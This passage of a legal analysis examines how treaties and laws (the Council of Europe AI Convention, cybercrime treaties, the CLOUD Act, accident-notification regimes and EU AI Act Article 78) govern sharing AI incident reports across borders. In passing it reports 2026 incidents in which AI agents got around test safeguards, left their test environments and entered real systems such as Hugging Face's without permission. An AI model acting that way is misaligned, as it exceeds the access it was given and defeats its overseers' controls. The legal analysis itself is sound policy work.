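- **Research and development.** The Convention does not apply to work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

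Article 25(2) applies even to research that the treaty otherwise excludes. The parties would have to exchange information about research risks, so the dispute over whether the AI Act's research exemption covered the Hugging Face break-in would matter little here.

The national security exclusion is harder to apply. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it covers activities only in so far as they relate to national security, whoever carries them out. The Convention still applies to ordinary police work and to dual-use systems used for purposes other than national security. A commercial developer's failed test therefore doesn't become a national security activity merely because its results alarm an intelligence agency, though a test the developer ran for that agency probably would be one.

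Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the Convention's treatment of public authorities and private actors to its origin as a treaty negotiated within the Council of Europe. Each party must declare whether it will apply the Convention's main principles to private companies or address their risks by other means. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other means, and the EU declared that it would rely on the AI Act. This choice concerns only Chapters II to VI. Article 25 is in Chapter VII, so a party cannot use its declaration to avoid exchanging information about companies.

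None of this binds anyone yet. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May. The Dutch government's treaty database then listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania became the 21st in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Some websites wrongly say the Convention entered into force in November 2025.

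The Convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027. Until it is in force, the law of treaties requires signatories only to avoid defeating the Convention's purpose, and keeping quiet about an incident would be very unlikely to do that.

China has not signed the Convention. It did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the Convention enters into force and the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

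### How much duty "as appropriate" leaves

The word "shall" creates a duty, but "as appropriate" lets each party judge when the duty applies, and "relevant" and "useful" widen that discretion. The parties must still exercise it in good faith, as international law requires in the performance of every treaty.

The International Court of Justice applied this limit in a dispute about a criminal case file. Djibouti had asked France for the record of a French investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. Their mutual assistance treaty allowed a state to refuse if sending the file would harm its essential interests. France refused because, according to the investigating judge, the file contained intelligence documents. In 2008 the Court held that the treaty gave France very wide discretion, subject to good faith, and that the refusal was permissible.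 It found that France had broken the treaty only by failing to tell Djibouti its reasons, and it did not order France to hand over the file.

Article 25(2) would probably work in much the same way, except that it has no duty to give reasons. A party would be in breach if it never shared anything, or if it withheld a warning only to spare a national company embarrassment and that motive could be proved. A party that withheld a root-cause analysis because it contained trade secrets would almost certainly not be in breach. The parties would therefore have a duty to consider honestly whether to share, which is more than any of the AI memoranda impose but much less than a duty to notify.

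A state that wanted to argue that Article 25(1) requires more could cite the Explanatory Report, which says the parties must give one another "the greatest measure of assistance". But the report is only an aid to interpretation, and the article itself uses the plainer words "shall co-operate".

Enforcement is also weak. Article 29 requires parties in dispute to negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, and it gives no court jurisdiction. The Conference of the Parties, which will meet regularly, can recommend how to interpret the Convention. It could use that power to recommend a common incident form or a list of contact points, neither of which the Convention contains.

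The Convention also has no confidentiality rules for the information that parties exchange. This may reduce sharing more than the soft wording does. An authority that holds a developer's confidential document has good reason to think it inappropriate to send the document to a government that has made no promises about how it will store it or who will see it.

Article 33 would give the United States another way to limit its duties, because it allows a federal state to reserve its position on matters that belong to its constituent states. The federal government would still have to exchange what it knew. But it might only have to encourage California, which receives incident reports under its own state law, to cooperate.

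### Warning another country's police

Police and prosecutors have had a treaty for this kind of exchange since 2001, the Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. It has about 80 parties, including the United States, the UK, Japan and most EU countries. China and Russia have not joined.

Article 26 allows what it calls "spontaneous information", meaning information that one party sends another without a request. As the Council of Europe's *The T-CY adopts a new Guidance Note on “Spontaneous Information”* explains, the receiving country may not even know that the information exists. Suppose the FBI were investigating a break-in by AI agents and found passwords from a Danish hospital among the stolen data. It could tell the Danish police at once. The conditions, which the Council of Europe's *Proposal to develop a guidance note on Article 26* (2024) reproduces, are easy to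 meet:

- the sender's own domestic law permits the disclosure;
- the information comes from the sender's own investigations;
- the sender considers that it might help the other party to start or carry out a criminal investigation, or might lead that party to ask for cooperation.

The word "might" in Article 26 is important for AI incidents because it is often unclear whether anyone has committed a crime. The Convention's offence of illegal access requires intent. OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a model is not a person who can be guilty of an offence. A prosecutor might conclude that there was no crime, or might suspect that somebody had deliberately removed a safeguard. The sender does not have to know whether there was a crime before sharing information under Article 26, because the investigation it might assist is meant to establish that.

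Before sending information under Article 26, the sender may also ask the recipient to keep it confidential or use it only in certain ways. If the recipient cannot comply, perhaps because its courts would have to show the material to a defendant, it must say so, and the sender then decides whether to send the information anyway. The FBI could, for example, give the Danish police the network addresses on condition that they do not pass them to a regulator or another country. Such conditions resemble originator control. If the recipient accepts the information on those terms, they bind it under international law, unlike a promise in a memorandum.

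Countries differ on whether the recipient may use such information in court. A Council of Europe guidance note based on parties' replies up to January 2025 covers this question. A careful sender would state in its conditions whether the recipient may use the information as evidence.

Article 26 says "may", so the FBI would break no treaty by withholding incident data. The article is also designed for criminal investigators. Test results from the UK AI Security Institute and documents that the EU AI Office obtains under the AI Act do not come from criminal investigations, so they would first have to reach a police force or prosecutor by some other lawful route.

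The Convention does help states act quickly. Every party must run a 24-hour contact point, and one party can ask another to make a company preserve data before the formal paperwork is complete. Preservation matters in AI incidents because companies may delete logs on a schedule, sometimes within weeks.

### Two newer crime treaties

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would let investigators obtain some data faster. It covers joint investigations, immediate cooperation in emergencies, and direct requests to service providers for subscriber details, according to Global Security Mag (2022). An emergency means a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. If a chatbot user in one country seemed about to carry out an attack in another, a contact point could use the emergency rules to seek the stored messages without first making a full request for legal assistance.

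States have been slow to ratify the Protocol since it opened for signature in May 2022. eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records ratifications by Serbia and Japan in 2023, then only signatures for a long time. Costa Rica later became the fourth state to ratify, according to CADE Project's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. That left the Protocol one short of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

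The UN Convention against Cybercrime is intended to have a wider membership. Its full title, in the draft the United Nations (2024) circulated that August, includes "the sharing of evidence in electronic form of serious crimes". A serious crime is one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. It need not involve hacking, so the evidence provisions could apply to an AI-assisted fraud or a killing planned with a chatbot. Like earlier UN crime treaties, the convention also lets authorities send information without a request and attach restrictions to it.

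China and the EU were among those that signed the convention when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign then. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Of the two previous UN crime treaties, one took about two years to reach that stage and the other about three. Human-rights groups object that a government could use the convention to obtain evidence against dissidents, since each state's own law sets the penalties for most crimes. A state may refuse a request if it has good reason to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

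### Asking for evidence through mutual legal assistance

When police need evidence that another country will not volunteer, they normally use mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. Hundreds of bilateral treaties provide for it. The United States has such treaties with the UK and China, and an agreement with the EU that supplements its treaties with the member states.

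If German prosecutors wanted the conversations between a suspect and an American chatbot, they would send a request to the US Department of Justice through Germany's central authority. American lawyers would check it against the treaty and US law, and a federal prosecutor would then ask a judge for a warrant. This requires probable cause, a higher standard than many countries apply. The company would hand over the conversations, and the Department of Justice would send them to Germany. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that American authorities took about ten months on average to fulfil a request.

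Through this procedure, states can obtain parts of the incident file that they probably wouldn't receive as spontaneous information. With a suitable court order, American authorities can obtain a company's root-cause analysis as well as its users' conversations. The treaties also restrict how the recipient may use the evidence. Under the US–EU agreement, the recipient may use it in criminal cases and to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security. For most other purposes, the recipient needs the sender's consent, unless the evidence has become public.

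Regulators can rarely get this help. The US–EU agreement covers national administrative authorities only when they are investigating conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors. An authority that expects neither outcome is not entitled to help. The AI Office meets neither condition, because it is not a national authority and it imposes administrative fines.

Such treaties also matter for personal data that companies hold in Europe. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is generally recognised only if it is based on an international agreement.

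### Whether American law protects chatbot logs

Foreign police would prefer to ask an American company for data directly, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 often prevents the company from complying. Unless an exception applies, the Act prohibits two kinds of business from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications: electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

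One exception allows disclosure with the user's consent. Another lets a company give message contents to a "governmental entity" when it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury, but the Act defines a governmental entity as an American one. A company covered by the Act could therefore warn the FBI about a user planning a murder in Lyon, and the FBI could warn the French police, but the company could not send the messages to the French police under this exception. The Act does let a company voluntarily give a foreign government account details such as names and login times, even though the company generally may not give them to an American one.

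In 2021 an American court had to decide whether a foreign state could obtain data despite this restriction. The Gambia was suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice and wanted posts and messages that Facebook had removed from accounts linked to Myanmar's military. A magistrate judge ordered Facebook to produce them, but a district judge set the order aside for private communications, holding that the Act still protected them.

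It is unsettled whether the Act protects conversations with a chatbot. Someone who writes to ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI's system, not using it to reach another person. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue, an airline, was not providing a communication service merely because passengers sent it information through its website. By that reasoning, the Act does not cover an ordinary chat either. A group chat in which several people talk to each other and to the model would more likely be covered.

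The argument that a chatbot is a remote computing service is stronger, since a user who uploads a contract for the model to summarise is sending data to be processed remotely. But the Act protects that data only if the company is not authorised to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. Many chatbot companies reserve the right to train models on conversations or review them for safety, which may remove that protection. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, but the ruling is weak authority because the state's supreme court agreed to review the case.

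A cautious company will behave as though the Act applies, because a wrongful disclosure could lead to lawsuits and waiting for a warrant rarely does. OpenAI's published policy already requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American authorities the content of conversations. Foreign police will therefore usually face the same requirement, whatever the courts decide about the Act.

The Act matters less for other parts of the incident file. It does not protect a developer's own root-cause analysis, because that is not a user's communication. It also would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from disclosing the logs of the test runs behind the incidents of summer 2026, because those runs involved no customers. The Act restricts service providers rather than agencies, so once the FBI has lawfully obtained a conversation, other rules govern whether the FBI can send it abroad.

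### Orders that go straight to the provider

The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements with trusted partner countries that lift the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure when a partner orders data from an American provider. The provider then responds directly to the foreign police, without a request to the Department of Justice or an American warrant. The US–UK agreement took effect in October 2022 and the US–Australia agreement in January 2024. The United States has also negotiated with the EU and Canada.

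The agreement removes the American obstacle, but the order's force comes from British law. To qualify, an order must meet several conditions:

- it concerns a serious crime, which in the US–UK agreement means one with a maximum sentence of at least three years;
- it identifies a specific person, account or device;
- it rests on credible facts, and a judge or another independent authority can review it;
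- it does not target an American citizen or resident, or anyone located in the United States.

British authorities made more than 20,000 requests to American providers in the agreement's first two years, nearly all of them for live interception. The agreement's definition of a provider includes companies that process computer data for the public, which seems broad enough to cover a chatbot company. British police investigating a death in Leeds could therefore probably order OpenAI to hand over the victim's conversations and receive them in days or weeks.

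British police could not use the UK-US CLOUD Act agreement to order a company to explain why its model behaved as it did. The agreement covers data about particular users, whereas a root-cause analysis is a company's own document about its product. The CLOUD Act also forbids a partner country to issue an order at the request of a third government, or for the purpose of giving one information. France therefore could not obtain an American company's chat logs by asking the UK to order them.

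### Treaties that make governments report

Governments have accepted binding duties to report accidents in other fields. The closest comparisons are the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, and Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation.

| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient and timing | Confidentiality |
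|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention | An accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, and may affect another state's radiological safety | States that may suffer physical effects, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); "forthwith" | Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| International Health Regulations | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern | The World Health Organization (WHO); within 24 hours of the state's assessment | WHO generally withholds notifications from other states until the event meets one of several conditions, such as confirmed international spread |
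| Annex 13 | An aircraft accident or serious incident | The states where the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer are based, and for larger aircraft the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); with minimum delay | Investigators withhold records such as cockpit recordings unless an authority finds that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm |

All three can apply to an AI incident if it causes the kind of harm they cover. If an AI agent interfered with a reactor and caused a release that could cross a border, the state would have to notify its neighbours and report the assumed or established cause once it was known. The International Health Regulations apply to outbreaks of any origin, so a state would have to report one even if somebody had designed the pathogen with a model's help. But the duty would be to report the outbreak. WHO has no need for a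 model's safety test results, and the Regulations give it no power to demand them from a developer.

The triggers are wider than the one in the AI Act because each can apply before anyone suffers harm. Under the nuclear convention, a probable release is enough. In aviation, a serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable. Health officials ask four questions: whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify. A similar test for AI might well have required notification about OpenAI's agents in June 2026, before any outside victim was known.

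Which states or bodies must be notified depends on the type of incident. Radiation travels with the wind, so the state notifies states downwind. A disease could spread anywhere, so the state notifies a central body that can judge who else needs to know. Aviation investigators need people who understand the aircraft, so the state where a crash happens must inform the state where the manufacturer is based. That state can send a representative, who gets access to the evidence but may not reveal the findings without the consent of the state leading the investigation. Investigators of an AI incident in Kenya involving an American model would likewise need the developer's expertise, and Annex 13 offers a tested way to involve the developer's government without making the evidence public.

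The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster until monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. States negotiated the nuclear convention within five months of the disaster. AI incidents are harder to detect from abroad. Nobody outside a company's network can tell whether a model has got out of its test environment, and even the victims may not notice. A government can report only what it knows, so an international duty to report AI incidents would depend on strong domestic reporting laws.

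States may report late even when a treaty gives them a clear duty and a deadline. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO could ask because the Regulations let it act on unofficial reports. No international body has a comparable right to question a government about an AI incident.

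States can also limit or abandon these duties. Under the Chicago Convention, a state that does not want to follow a standard in an annex can notify ICAO that its own practice differs. The United States left WHO in January 2026, but the Regulations are open to non-members, so it is unclear whether leaving ended its obligations under them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

A group of leaders asked for something similar for AI in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on the Finnish president's website on 21 September. It referred to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and entering real systems without permission. Among other things, it called on governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

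The list on the website had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye, with Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission;
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates;
- **Africa and North America:** Kenya, South Africa and Canada.

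The United States, China and the UK had not endorsed it, though other leaders could still do so. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because the leading AI developers are based there and the two governments are likely to hold much of the incident data.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures. The statement itself does not bind them. It "calls for" action, but has no ratification procedure and sets no deadline. It also does not specify whether "shared reporting" means that governments would send their reports to each other, file them with a common body, or only use the same form. The statement suggests that UN members explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, but does not mention incident reports there.

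Two days later, at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new threats. States would have to agree on the definition first, because a government cannot breach a duty to report "serious safety incidents" if nobody has agreed what they are. The EU and California already define reportable incidents differently.

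Some of the leaders who signed the Call could create a modest binding duty without negotiating anything new. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada have signed the Framework Convention but not ratified it. If all four ratified it, they and the EU would make five parties, including three Council of Europe member states, which is the minimum needed to bring Article 25 into force.

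## When may the EU pass a company's confidential report to a non-EU government?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission give a company's confidential information to a foreign regulator only if they have concluded a confidentiality arrangement. No such arrangement for AI appears to be public. Without one, the AI Office can send a foreign government a warning that contains no confidential information, or documents the company agrees to release, but it cannot send a confidential root-cause analysis if the company objects.

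These rules are in Article 78 of the Act, which also binds the national authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems.

### The date Article 78 took effect

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113(b) lists it among the provisions that started early, as *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* confirms the date. An unofficial online edition of the Act gives a date one year later on its page for *Article 78*, probably because most of the Act applies from August 2026. In July 2026 legislators formally adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks no changes to Article 78.

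OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins by the end of July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. If Article 78 had started to apply in August 2026 rather than a year earlier, only the EU's general secrecy rules would have covered those first disclosures.

### What officials must keep secret

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as an outside expert. They must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, along with classified information and security interests. The duty covers whatever they obtain while carrying out their tasks, so it applies to documents a company hands over voluntarily.

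In a 2006 case about Bank Austria, an EU court held that information deserves secrecy if only a limited number of people know it, if disclosure could cause serious harm, and if the interest at stake objectively merits protection. Stamping a document "confidential" is not enough. In later cases the courts gave little weight to a company's wish to hide the details of its own lawbreaking. OpenAI could therefore probably protect the description of a training method, but it would find it harder to protect a timeline of ignored alerts if the Commission had found that ignoring them broke the Act.

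Paragraph 1 also protects the authorities' own inspections and proceedings. Even if OpenAI agreed to release a document, the AI Office could withhold it to protect an investigation. This is a real possibility while the Commission prepares formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers under the Act. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The AI Office therefore cannot collect documents on behalf of a foreign government, and it may already have deleted the data if that government asks a year later. A pending investigation or court case would justify keeping the data longer.

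The Digital Omnibus added another limit for AI products. The AI Office now has sole charge of most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. Under the new Article 75a, it may use the information it collects about these products only for the purposes of the Act. A foreign agency that wanted the information for a consumer-fraud case would have trouble meeting that condition. The limit does not directly cover information the AI Office demands from model developers under Article 91.

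### Consulting the authority that supplied the information

Paragraph 3 covers information that EU authorities have shared with each other in confidence. Before disclosing it, the holder must consult the national authority that supplied it. If police, border or asylum authorities use the AI system for certain high-risk purposes and disclosure would endanger security, the holder must also consult those authorities. The wording is unclear enough that a lawyer could argue that both duties apply only in these security cases, so it is safer to consult the supplying authority every time.

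The Commission must consult the authority that supplied a file before giving it to a non-EU government, but it does not need that authority's consent. If Spain's authority had sent the Commission a file about a hiring tool, for example, the Commission could give it to Canada after asking for Spain's view, even if Spain objected. By contrast, the Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), for a law on the security of connected products, required the supplying authority's prior agreement.

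Paragraph 3 matters little for incidents involving the most powerful models, because their developers report directly to the AI Office and there is usually no national authority to consult. The amended Act requires the AI Office to forward some incident reports to the member state where the provider is based. Paragraph 3 would not oblige that state to consult the AI Office before disclosing them, although the general duty of EU institutions and member states to cooperate in good faith probably would.

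### Warnings that need no arrangement

Under paragraph 4, the secrecy rules do not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Paragraph 4 only preserves powers that exist elsewhere in the law. It does not itself allow officials to give confidential information to a non-EU government, even in an emergency. If it did, paragraph 5 would have no purpose.

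The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which applies to AI systems through Article 74 of the AI Act, contains one such power. It lets the Commission exchange information with foreign regulators under an international agreement. The agreement must be reciprocal and contain confidentiality rules that correspond to the EU's own, so this route faces the same obstacle.

Paragraph 4 is more useful for warnings that contain no secrets. Suppose a developer told the AI Office that its model could exploit a flaw in hospital software. The Office could tell foreign governments which versions of the software were vulnerable and leave out the developer's account of how training had produced the ability. It could also ask the developer to warn those governments itself, which may be faster.

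Paragraph 4 also preserves any duty under a member state's law to give information to criminal investigators. If a French prosecutor lawfully obtained a document, the crime treaties might allow the prosecutor to send it abroad.

### The Trade Secrets Directive

The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets common rules for lawsuits over stolen or leaked trade secrets. Article 78 protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of that directive. Article 5 requires courts to dismiss a claim if the person who disclosed the secret was:

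- exercising freedom of expression, including journalism;
- revealing wrongdoing in order to protect the public interest;
- a worker informing the workers' representatives;
- protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

The Commission might argue that preventing deaths abroad is such a legitimate interest, and that it can therefore share secrets without meeting the conditions of paragraph 5. This argument is weak for ordinary transfers, because Article 5 provides a defence in a lawsuit and does not give public bodies a power to disclose. According to recital 18, the directive does not release public authorities from their duties of confidentiality. A court might be more receptive to the argument in an emergency where identifiable people are in danger and there is no time to arrange anything else.

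Article 1 of the directive is more helpful to the Commission, because it preserves rules that require or allow public bodies to disclose information that businesses have submitted to them. If the Commission satisfies paragraph 5, the company therefore cannot use the directive to challenge the transfer.

The EU may have to pay damages if the Commission wrongly discloses confidential information. In the 1970s, Stanley Adams, an executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of his employer's anticompetitive conduct. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents from which the company could identify him, and the Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses.

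A company can also try to stop a transfer in advance. In a 1986 case brought by the chemicals company AKZO, the Court held that before the Commission shows a company's business secrets to a complainant, it must hear the company, give a reasoned decision, and leave the company time to go to court. A developer would probably demand the same treatment before its report went abroad. The courts can suspend a disclosure while they consider the case, as they did in 2013 when the glassmaker Pilkington objected to what the Commission planned to publish. These procedures are poorly suited to a report that another government needs the same day.

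### The conditions of paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (non-EU countries) on four conditions.

The exchange must be necessary, but the text does not specify for what purpose. EU courts usually ask whether something less intrusive would have worked, so if a summary or redacted version would let the other regulator act, the Commission should send that instead of the whole root-cause analysis. It is less clear whether an exchange can be necessary purely to protect people abroad, because Article 1 of the Act describes its aim as protection against AI's harmful effects "in the Union". The Commission would have a stronger case if it expected something useful to European safety in return, such as the other regulator's findings about the same model.

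The exchange must also respect relevant provisions of international and trade agreements. This condition matters only where an agreement covers the subject. The EU–UK trade agreement, for example, generally prevents each side from demanding source code owned by the other side's companies. It makes an exception for regulators protecting the public online, but requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The Commission would have to take these safeguards into account if a file contained a British developer's code.

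A confidentiality arrangement must be in place before the EU shares the information. The word "arrangement" seems to allow a non-binding text, but the Commission cannot assume that it may sign one alone. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addition to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, because the Council had not approved it. Article 78 implies that the Commission can conclude confidentiality arrangements, but involving the Council would still be prudent.

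A member state could apparently make its own arrangement with a non-EU government. Ireland might want one, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. But the arrangement would cover only documents that Irish authorities lawfully held, and the Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models.

Finally, the arrangement must guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". The Act does not define this phrase, and how strict a standard it sets is an open question. EU securities law requires foreign regulators to offer secrecy guarantees "at least equivalent" to the EU's, which may suggest that "adequate" demands less. In data-protection law, however, the Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that an adequate level of protection means one "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A company would cite that ruling to argue for the stricter standard, and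 the Commission would answer that business secrets are not a fundamental right of the same kind as personal privacy. Either way, paragraph 5 does not require the formal adequacy decision used for personal data.

Whatever the standard, a non-binding arrangement cannot guarantee much unless the recipient's domestic law also protects the report. The Commission would need to know whether the recipient's officials face penalties for leaks, whether journalists or litigants could obtain the report, and whether the recipient could pass it to other agencies.

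### Is an AI security institute a regulatory authority?

The Act does not define "regulatory authority" either. The term ordinarily means a body that makes or enforces rules, and the UK AI Security Institute does neither. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the institute with the AI Office and found that only the AI Office supports the implementation of rules and investigates infringements. CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency.

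The wording of other EU laws offers some support for excluding the institutes. The Cyber Resilience Act proposal allowed exchanges with "relevant authorities" of third countries, which would easily cover them. The Commission proposed both laws, so the AI Act's narrower term, "regulatory authorities", may be deliberate. But it may also have come from older product law, since the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a very similar clause.

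The Commission has a reasonable argument for sharing reports with the UK institute or CAISI, but a developer would probably have a better one against it, at least if the institute were the real recipient. EU courts interpret laws in light of their purpose, and an institute's staff may be the people best able to understand an incident report. The UK institute is also part of a government department whose ministers have some regulatory powers, and CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, enforces export controls. The Commission could conclude an arrangement with the department and treat the institute as its technical adviser. A developer could reply that this makes the word "regulatory" meaningless, since almost every government department regulates something.

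A safer arrangement would name a regulator with a role in the incident, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, or Ofcom, which regulates online safety in the UK. The arrangement could let the regulator consult the institute under the same secrecy terms. This would work less well for incidents that no regulator has the power to investigate.

Thurnherr and colleagues proposed that the AI Office and the UK institute tell each other about incidents reported at home, but separately monitor highly sensitive ones, such as a cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Most of the incidents of summer 2026 would fall into that category, so even this proposal would leave out some of the most useful reports.

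### Whether the EU has an arrangement for AI

The EU has many AI partnerships, but none that visibly satisfies paragraph 5. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) surveys its cooperation with twelve partners. The EU works on AI with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada through digital partnerships, and with India through a trade and technology council. A similar council with the United States is no longer active, but in April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington. The survey's summary mentions no confidentiality arrangement with any of the twelve partners, though one could exist, since governments do not always publish such texts.

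Singapore is the most obvious candidate to receive such reports, but the published descriptions of its 2024 arrangement with the AI Office mention no promise of confidentiality. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) reported that the AI Office's partner is Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which is based at a university and does not regulate anyone.

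The AI Office can work with foreign institutes in many ways without relying on paragraph 5. According to the European Commission, the office contributed to a joint exercise on testing AI agents for cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information, and the institutes' network published the results. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that in autumn 2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. To cover confidential incident reports, that cooperation would have to include a confidentiality arrangement. The UK–EU digital partnership that Shepherd described could contain one.

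### How competition and medicines regulators share secrets

EU authorities in other fields already exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, and their arrangements show what paragraph 5 would involve.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Can a company's secrets move without its consent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US competition agreement, 1991 | Binding | Generally no |
| EU–Swiss competition agreement, 2013 | Binding | Yes, if both authorities are investigating the same or related conduct |
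| EU–US medicines arrangements, from 2003 | Non-binding written commitments | Yes, including trade secrets in inspection reports since 2017 |

The 1991 agreement does not override either side's secrecy laws, so when the Commission and an American agency review the same merger, they ask the companies for written consent, called a waiver, to share their confidential documents. Companies often agree because they want both reviews to finish quickly and reach compatible results. A developer under investigation in several countries might sign a waiver for similar reasons, and the AI Office could ask for one today. The developer is less likely to agree if the other government might sue it.

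The Swiss agreement removes the need for consent in some cases, but sets tight limits. The recipient may generally use the information only to enforce competition law against the same or related conduct, for the purpose stated in the request, and may not use it to punish individuals. The authorities may not exchange what a company confessed in return for leniency unless the company agrees in writing. A similar agreement for AI incidents could let regulators share a root-cause analysis when both are investigating the same incident, with extra protection for reports that the developer volunteered.

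The medicines arrangements fit paragraph 5 most closely. In 2003 the Commission and the European Medicines Agency agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to exchange confidential information about medicines. Under such commitments, the recipient promises not to publish the information without permission and to warn the sender if a court or legislature demands it. For years the FDA still removed trade secrets from the inspection reports it sent to Europe. In August 2017 the three bodies signed a new commitment that let the FDA send complete reports.

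AI officials could copy much of this text within months, but the relationship behind it would be harder to copy. The FDA and its European counterparts regulate the same products, inspect the same kinds of factories and save work by relying on each other's findings. The United States has no federal AI regulator in a comparable position.

### Does Article 78 protect secrecy too broadly?

*Secrecy Without Oversight*, an essay by the lawyer Gauci on the Oxford Business Law Blog, argues that Article 78 lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. Companies can assert confidentiality with little evidence, it argues, while authorities have to fight for access. The essay proposes giving companies 30 days to justify their claims and requiring them to prove specific harm from disclosure. Regulators would examine sensitive material in secure facilities.

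Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check, and the credit-scoring company would not fully explain the result. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy in such a case must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides the matter.

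The essay misreads Article 78 in two places. It quotes a rule that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, but those words are not in the article. It also treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, when the phrase limits what authorities may request. More importantly, Article 78 requires authorities to keep information secret but gives companies no right to refuse them documents. The Commission can fine a model developer that withholds information. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can also impose daily penalties on the makers of many AI products until they comply.

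Gauci's criticism applies more strongly to sharing abroad. Article 78 has no test that lets the Commission weigh a trade secret against the danger to people in another country. Without a confidentiality arrangement, even a very small commercial interest can keep a foreign regulator from getting a confidential report it urgently needs. A narrow emergency exception, with notice to the company afterwards, would fix this without weakening secrecy in ordinary cases.

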